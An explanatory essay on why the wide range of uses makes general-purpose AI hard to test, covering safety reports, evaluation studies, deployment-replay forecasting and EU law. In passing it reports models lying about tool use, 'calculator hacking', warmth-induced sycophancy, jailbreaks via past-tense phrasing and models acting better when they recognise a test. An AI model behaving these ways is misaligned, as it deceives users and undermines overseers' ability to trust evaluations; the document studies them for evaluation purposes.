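# Why the breadth of uses makes the risks of general-purpose AI hard to anticipate

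## What the 2025 report claims and how the argument runs

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as filtering spam or playing chess. A general-purpose chatbot can draft a letter, explain a blood test and look for security flaws in computer code, and its users decide which of these it does.

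The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI and on methods for managing them, but makes no policy recommendations. The countries at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members of the report's advisory panel.

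Section 3.2.1 of that edition is a list of six technical challenges that complicate the handling of many different risks. Item B has the heading "The breadth of use cases complicates safety assurance". The claim is that people use these systems for many tasks, often ones that nobody anticipated, and in many contexts, so that it is hard to assure safety across all the uses that matter. Four observations support it:

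- Inputs and outputs are often open-ended. A user can type anything, and the system can answer with any text or image.
- People speak thousands of languages, which makes it very hard to assure a language model's safety in all of them.
- Models that handle images and sound as well as text had become more common since the previous spring, and each added type of data widens the range of situations that might set off harmful behaviour.
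- The diffuse effects of a system on the world around it are out of reach of any laboratory study before release.

The writers conclude that "it is intractable to exhaustively test a system in all relevant usage contexts". They also mention companies redirecting their systems to get around regulations, though this point concerns law more than testing.

A general-purpose AI *model* is the trained program, such as GPT-4. A general-purpose AI *system* is a model together with the interface, instructions, tools and filters through which people use it, as in the ChatGPT app. The *developer* trains the model. A *deployer* puts a model or system into use for its own purposes, often without having trained it, as a bank does with a customer-service bot. In the 2025 edition's glossary, "developer" also covers anyone who integrates or adapts a model, which makes it less clear who can test what. A *use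 case* is a task together with the people, setting and stakes involved. An *open-ended domain* is a setting with so many possible situations that developers cannot anticipate and test them all.

A *hazard* is any event or activity that could cause harm, and *risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A wrong drug dose on a screen is a hazard. The risk depends on how often someone acts on it and how badly that harms the patient.

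### The wording from 2024 to 2026

The claim predates the 2025 edition. Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues put it first among seven technical "risk factors", meaning conditions that make harms more likely or worse, in the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024). They reasoned that nobody can evaluate every downstream use because a system's safety depends on the context of use and its outputs are open-ended.

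The interim report also states the idea more generally. The *risk surface* of a technology is the sum of the ways it can cause harm through accident or malice, and the report predicts that it will grow as a technology becomes more general. The report contrasts chatbots with spam filters. Engineers can measure with fair confidence how often a spam filter makes its typical error, sending a genuine message to the junk folder. Toxic language from a chatbot is harder to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts as toxic, and partly because the answer depends on the prompt and the user's intention.

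The 2024 text refers in one place to all "realistic" uses and in another to all "possible" ones, while the 2025 report refers only to "realistic" or "relevant" uses. The word "possible" made the claim nearly empty, since nobody has tested a hammer or a spreadsheet in all possible uses either. The 2025 wording makes it a serious claim about general-purpose AI, but it assumes that somebody can tell in advance which uses are realistic, which is much of what is in dispute.

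The 2026 edition no longer treats the breadth of uses as a separate item. It includes it in the *evaluation gap*, the difference between what tests before release show and how a system performs or does harm in real use. The edition now says that the diversity of possible uses makes it "very difficult", a milder phrase than "intractable", to design tests that anticipate every way a system might fail.

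Under a separate heading, the 2025 report also discusses the reliance of many sectors on a few models. When one model is built into products in healthcare, finance and education, developers and regulators struggle to find out everything it does there. The interim report had already listed the difficulty of tracking use, but it classed this as a societal problem, separate from the technical ones. The 2026 text connects the difficulty of tracking use to the technical problem of testing, because people who cannot see what a model is doing cannot design thorough tests for it.

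### The argument in premises

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. The set of uses is open. Nobody can write a complete list of them before release.
2. Whether an output does harm depends on the use.
3. Tests before release cover only uses that somebody thought of.
4. So passing the tests does not assure safety in all uses.

The same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it and how. Suppose a chatbot states that a healthy adult can take up to four grams of paracetamol a day. That is correct, and harmless to a pharmacy student revising for an exam. But a parent who applies it to a small child could cause serious harm, as could a heavy drinker with a failing liver who reads it as permission. An evaluator who grades answers for accuracy would mark it right in all three cases, because the danger lies in facts about the reader that the question did not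 mention.

To support its conclusion, though, the argument needs a further premise, that good behaviour in the tested uses is weak evidence about the untested ones. None of the three editions states this premise at this point. Without it, the same argument would apply to bridges, which engineers test under only some loads. They infer how a bridge will bear the rest, and nobody thinks bridges unsafe for that reason.

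Some evidence supports this. The interim report cites research in which chatbots complied more often with harmful requests in languages that were scarce in their training data. The 2026 edition describes how researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A human expert who refused to explain how to make a weapon would probably still refuse if asked how people used to make it. If such small changes can undo a tested behaviour, predicting performance in untested uses from test results is much less reliable for these models than for steel and concrete. It would then take statistics and experiments to determine how much a given sample of tests establishes.

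### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Some evaluators test for the most dangerous things a model can do, rather than working from a list of its uses. In an uplift study, for example, they measure how much better people perform a potentially harmful task with the model than without it. If a model gives no real help towards making a pathogen, even with the best prompts and tools the evaluators can devise, then it gives no such help to anyone else, however many other uses it has.

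The 2025 edition contains an argument of this kind in its discussion of *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. It describes a hypothetical developer showing that a system is incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. According to item B, testing cannot cover that full range of settings.

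The objection holds for some risks. Developing weapons and carrying out serious cyberattacks require rare skills that specialists can specify fairly well, and a model without those skills is safe in that respect wherever people use it. But any fluent model can give bad advice, so that risk depends on how often it does so, to whom, and whether they check. A biased tool for screening job applicants does harm through thousands of small decisions, none of which requires any special capability. Dependence on a chatbot may build up over months without any single answer being at fault. Greater capability can raise or lower these risks, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but its users may stop looking for them.

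The objection is also weaker now where it was strongest. It assumes that evaluators can draw out the worst a model can do, yet a little extra training on well-chosen data can raise a model's abilities in a specific field after the evaluation. More importantly, the objection helps only if evaluators can conclude that the model lacks the capability. The 2026 edition reports that several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Safety then depends on refusals and filters that have to work for every language, phrasing and disguise a user might try, so the openness of the inputs matters even for a risk that had seemed not to depend on it.

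### The system-safety critique

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which appeared about a week after the 2025 edition, raises a more radical objection. It draws on system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies and controls hazards over the whole life of a system. In this tradition, which owes much to the engineer Nancy Leveson, safety is a property of the whole system, which includes the software, the people who operate it, their work instructions and the environment. Calling software safe is therefore meaningless without specifying where it will run. On this view, testing a model is the wrong way to establish safety, even if the tests cover more uses.

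Dobbe accuses the report's writers of confusing safety with reliability, which, unlike safety, can be examined in a model on its own. Reliability is not enough for safety, because an extremely accurate facial recognition system may be more dangerous for its accuracy when used by people who want to persecute a minority. Reliability is also not always necessary for safety. Weather models in aviation are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather.

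If this is right, the conclusion of the four-step argument still holds, but for a different reason. Passing tests would not assure a model's safety even if it had a single use and evaluators had covered that use completely, because the tests leave out the people and procedures around the model. Breadth would then worsen the problem but not be its root cause. Dobbe explains how breadth does this using Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical limits that constrain a machine's designers, so its designers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should or should not do. Dobbe considers general-purpose AI the extreme case and "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. In many safety-critical settings, a simpler model with a narrower purpose would be more sensible.

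Dobbe's disagreement with the report is smaller than the tone suggests. The report also recommends system-safety methods, as Dobbe acknowledges, and criticises current evaluations for concentrating on the model and neglecting system design, users and setting. There are also two reasons to keep testing models. First, a model that can help with a cyberattack, or whose refusals weaken in a particular language, carries that property into every product built on it, and a deployer may be unable to detect or fix the fault. Second, system safety needs a system with a boundary. A hospital can analyse how its nurses will use a tool and write a protocol, but a public chatbot has no protocol and its users decide what to use it for. Dobbe's advice to choose simpler models can guide the hospital, but it does little for somebody who asks a chatbot about chest pains. The breadth of uses undermines assurance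 most in cases like this, whichever discipline supplies the method.

### Three failures under one heading

"Hard to assure" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes nobody foresees a use. Item B contains no example of this failure, although the word "unanticipated" brings it to mind. Its main illustration is the world's languages, which linguists have catalogued, and every chatbot developer knows that speakers of Yoruba or Quechua may use the product.

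The problem with languages is that developers do not test a use they foresee. Elsewhere, the 2025 report notes that some evaluations run only in English and assume a Western cultural context, even when the model is supposed to work in many languages. Money and help from native speakers would narrow that gap, but they would not let developers test for a use nobody has thought of. For unforeseen uses, developers can release a system in stages and watch what people do with it. Diffuse social effects can be foreseeable and still impossible to test beforehand. For example, people can foresee that millions of users might come to rely on a chatbot for decisions, but there is no such effect to measure until the chatbot is widely used.

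Developers also fail to prevent some harms that they know about and test for. Users found ways round the safety training of OpenAI's model o1 within days of its release. Researchers undid the safeguards of an older model, GPT-3.5, by training it further on only ten examples of harmful text. The breadth of uses explains little of this, because developers foresaw that people would ask for criminal instructions, and such instructions are dangerous in almost any setting. The interim report's paragraph on breadth included "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and so conflated failing to anticipate a harm with failing to prevent it. The 2025 report moved jailbreaks to a separate item on harmful behaviour that persists despite efforts to remove it.

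The distinction affects who is responsible for the damage. Dobbe objects to the report's description of harm from malfunctions as "unintended harm". A lay user may not expect a malfunction, but once developers and deployers know that it occurs, they can foresee the harm and it is their job to prevent it. The fact that nobody can foresee every use is a fair defence when a use surprised everyone, but not when the developer's own testers had already found the fault.

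## What tests before release can and cannot show

A model that answers 10,000 test questions safely may still have a failure rate above zero. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. With 95% confidence, then, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.03%. A model that fails at that rate would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million conversations. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million, testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

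Even this bound applies to real use only if the tests are a random sample from the *usage distribution*, the share of real use that each kind of task and user makes up. Imagine a model with two uses. One makes up 99% of traffic and fails once in 100,000 conversations. Nobody has tested the other, which makes up 1% of traffic and fails once in 100. The overall rate is the sum, over all uses, of share of use × failure rate in that use:

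0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

That is about eleven times the rate in the tested use, and the neglected use accounts for 91% of the failures. Further tests of the main use would only measure its low failure rate more precisely.

A random sample of real conversations would work better. Out of 10,000, about a hundred would come from the neglected use, and the chance of catching at least one failure would be roughly two in three, even if no tester had thought of that use. But a model has no real traffic before release, and most tests are not samples of anyone's use. Experts write them, borrow them from exams, or pick them because earlier models failed them.

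### Experiments on the evaluation gap

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Two recent experiments compared benchmark scores with behaviour in conditions closer to real use.

Many companies now train chatbots to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their headline finding is that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The increase averaged 7.4 points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. On standard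 benchmarks of general knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Training on curt versions of the same conversations caused no comparable loss, so the warmth is more likely to be the cause than the extra training.

The researchers found these errors in a laboratory, using question sets that developers already have, so the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report goes too far in taking this study to imply that some harms surface only during deployment. The usual checks did not include a sad user, but adding one took a single sentence per question. Developers could have foreseen this use and tested it. The harder problem is that somebody else may make the model warm later. In an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm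 and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers also gave two models a written instruction to be warm, as a company might when building a product on another firm's model. The effect was weaker and less consistent, but errors still rose by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

For the second experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members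 used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users and named a relevant condition more often.

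The transcripts help explain why. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. Chatbots correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

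Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below 20%. When a language model played the patients in place of the participants, it did better than the real people, and its results correlated only weakly with theirs.

The three models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out symptoms they did not have, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a patient would fare with a chatbot today. The comparison between test methods is more likely to hold up. A test before release can show how people fare with a model if it includes human participants. But this study needed 2,400 responses to cover ten scenarios in one country, and nobody could repeat that for every use of a general-purpose model.

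*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap between benchmark scores and real-world results in medicine to unstated assumptions, such as that users ask clear questions, rather than to badly designed benchmarks. On this account, a higher score will not close that gap if the assumption is false, and no benchmark can show that the outcome it measures resembles the outcome for patients. Tests can show more about coding, because testers can run a program in a sealed environment and see whether it works.

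The 2026 edition also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The edition gives no failure rate. A model that failed once in 10,000 interactions would still give about thirty such answers in a sample of that size, so the number of interactions alone cannot show how large the gap was between benchmark scores and performance in real use.

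### Tests across languages

Languages were the 2025 report's main example of breadth, and public bodies have since begun working together to test models in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The tests used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

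Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. On privacy, however, both models scored lower in English than in the best of the other languages. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. For these two models, good behaviour in English was therefore fair evidence of average behaviour in other languages, but poor evidence of how well they would withstand a deliberate attack.

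Each full set had only 100 prompts about violent crime, so by the 3/n rule even a perfect score would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. Translation also changed what some prompts tested. The Cantonese annotators judged answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and by that standard some prompts about malicious use no longer described anything malicious.

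The exercise also exposed a weakness in automated grading, which large-scale testing depends on. A language model graded all the answers, and people who checked its grades disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, they disagreed because the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful content, and the grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

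### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply on one attempt in a hundred or one in a billion, and a single refusal looks the same either way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step method to measure how close the model came, much as an engineer measures how far a bridge bends under a load as well as whether it stands.

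1. Take a small set of queries, say 1,000. For each one, estimate the *elicitation probability* p, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. Testers can sample many answers, or compute the model's probability of producing a particular harmful sentence.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
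3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(fraction) = aψ + b, where "fraction" is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line at the top of the range.
4. Extend the line to the point where the fraction is 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the worst query among n, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

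To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, but the straight line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the obvious alternative, a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

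Rare failures also become likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A developer who looked only for a single reliable jailbreak would miss this risk.

The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, so it accounts for the scale of use but not the breadth. In the example of the two uses, it could forecast rare failures in the main use but not failures in the neglected one. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries, in the hope that future ones will resemble them.

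### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method in June, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the technical details. The procedure is simple:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
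2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Have a grading model label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Some 700,000 of them came from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks in use and served to check the forecasts. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. Over three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied a good deal, as four of the 20 show (incidents per 100,000 replies):

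| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay's most favourable result was in predicting whether a rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 (54%). These cases are pooled over three releases and cover only disallowed content such as hate or sexual material, because the existing test has no prompts for misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools. Nobody can tell before a release which rates will change that much, and over all 27 comparable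 cases replay was right in 20 and the existing test in 16. Three of the existing test's six misses among the 13 cases were on extremist content. The test found none from any of the models and so predicted no change, but the real rate changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18.

Replay had a harder time beating a forecast that reused the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, which favours a forecast of no change. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and replay came closer in eight of those.

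OpenAI's announcement correctly describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, but the published results rest on a second set of forecasts, registered after the release. The team registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly beat either the existing test or the previous rate.

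The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated release of that model, they found it. Replay can therefore reveal a failure that nobody had listed, though this is the only example so far. They trace the forecasting error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, they estimate, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. People's requests to ChatGPT had evidently not changed very much between the two releases.

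Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified nearly all conventional test material as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

Developers can test a new model on a random sample of last month's conversations, which includes uses that no tester would have listed, roughly in proportion to how common they are. This undermines one premise of the argument that these risks are intractable, that tests before release cover only uses somebody thought of. For the ordinary use of a chatbot that already has millions of users, a developer can now estimate many failure rates in advance, often to within a factor of two or three.

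### What past traffic leaves out

The study used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. It excluded file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise and all traffic from the interface other companies use to build on the models. Much of the breadth of use described as a concern in the 2025 report lies in that excluded traffic. A new ability can also lead to new uses, and Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the forecasts would remain accurate after a jump in ability.

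Sampling conversations is still likely to miss rare, severe harms. OpenAI puts the lower limit of what its experiments can detect at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen about ten times in 100 million. For such harms, developers still need tests of dangerous capabilities and *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

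The grader also scores only the text, without information about who reads it or what they do next. Most of the failures Bean and colleagues found arose in the interaction between the person and the model, but replay stops after one reply.

Agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, are difficult to test safely because a new model repeating an old task on live systems might delete files or leak data. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When this second model had a copy of the original code, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. But OpenAI had the complete state of the code for those sessions, and it would seldom have the equivalent for a customer's systems.

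Outsiders have no private traffic to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers held with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through newer models. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, and they suggest that the ways people ordinarily talk to chatbots change more slowly than the models do.

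Forecasts made by replaying WildChat conversations through a model are least accurate where use has changed most. In the six categories most closely tied to agents, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than in the rest. They could measure this only because they work at OpenAI and could compare the forecasts with its private records. An outside auditor can make the same kind of forecast for another company's model but cannot check its accuracy.

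## What the breadth of uses means for organisations that deploy the models

OpenAI's forecasts leave out the traffic of companies that build on its models. Those companies can see how their own customers and staff use a model, but they know little about how the developer trained it or where it tends to fail. A safety test needs knowledge of both the model and its use, and neither the developer nor the deploying company has all of it.

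Suppose a police force wants a tool that summarises witness statements. A developer trains a general model and sells access to it. A software company instructs the model to write one-page summaries, connects it to the case files and sells the tool to the force. Officers and prosecutors then read the summaries, sometimes without opening the statements. If a summary leaves out a witness's remark that it was too dark to see a face, a prosecutor may give too much weight to that witness's identification of a suspect.

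| | Can test | Can hardly test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the model invents or omits facts in ordinary documents, and whether a new version does so more | Confidential statements, and what officers do with the summaries |
| Software company | The whole tool on mock statements, including the effect of its own instructions | The model's training and internal workings |
| Police force | Errors on its own past statements, and whether officers notice them | Why the model makes an error, and whether the next version will repeat it |

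Organisations along the supply chain could share some of this knowledge. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers disclose whom they supply and study how their training decisions affect fairness later on. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, would disclose information about their users and run evaluations in their own setting. One of the paper's examples is speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can measure that difference in a laboratory. But if a court uses the software for its transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record, and only somebody who knows the court's procedures can tell what damage they do.

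### How a prompt replaces the work of building a tool

Police forces used AI long before chatbots, for example to match faces or to estimate whether somebody would reoffend. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that building such narrow tools also produced much of the evidence about their safety. To build a reoffending model, engineers have to specify what it predicts, collect past cases with known outcomes, and train it to reduce the gap between prediction and outcome. By the time the model works, they have an error rate that they can compare across ethnic groups. Relins and Birks cite several tools that were inaccurate or unfair, but researchers could find those faults because each tool had one task and a definition of success.

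With a general model, somebody can write a prompt and have a summarising tool that appears to work before anyone has defined a good summary or collected examples of one. The safety work therefore becomes optional. Relins and Birks examine how this affects four properties that guidance on police AI usually requires.

Accuracy is harder to judge in a summary than in a face match. A face match is right or wrong, but a summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true. Without an agreed standard of success, results from one setting may reveal little about how a model will perform in another. Bias is also harder to measure. A model might describe one man as "aggressive" and another who behaved in the same way as "distressed", and a table of error rates would not show the difference. In some research, models passed standard bias tests but associated race with criminality when researchers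 tested them indirectly.

To explain a reoffending model's score, analysts can vary the inputs and see which ones change it. A general-purpose model can write out reasons for its answer, but studies cited by Relins and Birks found that such reasons often don't reflect how the model produced it. An officer who reads a plausible justification may therefore trust the summary more with no better reason to.

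The argument about accountability is the most practical. An officer who receives a risk score adds knowledge that the tool lacks and then decides. When a tool summarises a statement, it replaces the officer's own reading, and the officer can find out what it left out only by reading the full statement. A police force that wants a thorough human check therefore has to give up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

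Relins and Birks recommend that police forces choose a narrow tool wherever one is feasible, which is close to Dobbe's advice. They also want a pause on operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there are evaluation methods and findings specific to police work. An independent body would decide when there is enough evidence, and could require a new evaluation whenever a model changes. They want the pause now because a force will find it hard to withdraw a tool once its staff depend on it and its leaders have promised savings from it.

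Relins and Birks base their argument on one sector. They did not test a summarising tool, count its errors, or check their prediction that other public services will fail in the same way. The pause is also hard to square with their claim that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions. A force could partly avoid this problem by running the tool on closed cases, or alongside officers who never see its output. That would measure the tool's errors, but not how much officers come to rely on the summaries.

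### Testing a use that is narrower than the model

A police force that uses a model to summarise witness statements needs to know how often the summaries omit or distort something important. It does not need the model to be safe for unrelated uses, such as tax advice. Officers could mark the times, places, descriptions and expressions of doubt in 500 old statements and count how many appear correctly in the summaries. They could also test for bias by changing only the suspect's name and comparing the summaries. Neither test requires access to the model's internal workings.

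Sampling also makes the dilemma about human checks less severe, because reading 500 statements closely to estimate an error rate is far less work than reading 50,000. But the error rate does not show which summaries are wrong, so in a serious case somebody still has to read the statement.

Singapore has tried this kind of testing with real deployers. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, began matching 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the tests, which covered applications such as a bank's internal question-answering tool, an airport chatbot and software for screening job candidates. Twelve of the 17 applications were for an organisation's own staff, and in 12 a person reviewed or acted on the output. The testers had to examine the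 whole application, not just the model inside it. Only five of the 17 projects used standard benchmarks, mainly for general hazards such as toxic content. Nine used test data specific to the application, and ten simulated unusual situations.

The project most like the police example was at Changi General Hospital, where a tool summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The testing firm, Softserve, compared the facts the model extracted with those an expert identified. It then ran the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation they implied. Testing the two steps separately helps show whether the model misread a report or misapplied the guideline. The foundation warns that a general score for summary quality may give every fact equal weight, even though a missing polyp count can make a colonoscopy summary useless.

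This counts against the strongest version of Relins and Birks's claim about accuracy. There may be no general standard for a good summary, but an expert can set one for a particular purpose. That is easier in medicine, where a guideline specifies which facts matter, than in a criminal investigation, where the colour of a car may seem trivial until a second witness mentions it.

The pilot is evidence of what deployers find difficult, but not of how safe the applications were, because its organisers chose not to see the test results. Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, even at organisations with years of records. At the hospital, for instance, experts had to annotate old records again before the testers could use them. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours in total, and most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without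 a failure rule out only failure rates above 1%. A force that produced 50,000 summaries a year could pass such a test and still produce 500 faulty ones.

Even specialists can overestimate what a test establishes. In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. If failures are independent, that confidence requires about 92,000 prompts. With 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63%.

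A tool with a narrow purpose can still receive a wide range of inputs. Ten of the 17 applications were chatbots that could hold a conversation over several turns, and a traveller can type anything into an airport chatbot. The purpose can also change. Relins and Birks describe a summary of an incident report that seems to be only an administrative convenience until a supervisor reads it when deciding whether to escalate a concern about somebody's safety. Tests of the first use provide little evidence about the second, and a new version of the model may invalidate tests of either. A use therefore stays narrow only if the deployer restricts what staff can ask the tool to do and who may rely on its answers.

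### How EU law divides the burden

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly ties many duties to a declared purpose. It distinguishes a "provider", who develops an AI system or model or places it on the market, from a "deployer", who uses a system in a professional capacity. In the police example, the software company would normally be the provider of the tool and the police force its deployer.

The *intended purpose* of a system is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the conditions of use. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of both. They must consider predictable uses even if the instructions forbid them, but they do not have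 to anticipate every possible use.

This works well for software that screens job applicants but less well for a general model, whose declared purpose may be almost anything. The Act therefore gives developers of general models separate duties. They must give the companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal obligations. That narrows the gap in knowledge between developers and these companies, but a force cannot learn from documents about a model how it will handle the force's own statements.

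Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning harms on a scale that could affect the EU market or society as a whole. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets out how. Developers start with four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then look for others by considering what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people may use it. Like tests of dangerous capabilities, starting from severe harms avoids the need for a complete list of uses, but it gives smaller harms less attention. Raman and colleagues object that the code prioritises serious incidents and malfunctions over the cumulative effects of biased outputs. Such an assessment could easily miss a model that describes one ethnic group a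 little more harshly in thousands of police summaries.

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes a system high-risk when it wasn't before. The high-risk list includes tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. If a police force in the EU used an ordinary office chatbot to judge which witnesses were credible, the force would become the provider of a high-risk system. The organisation that chose the use would then be responsible for it, even though it would still know little about the model.

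The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

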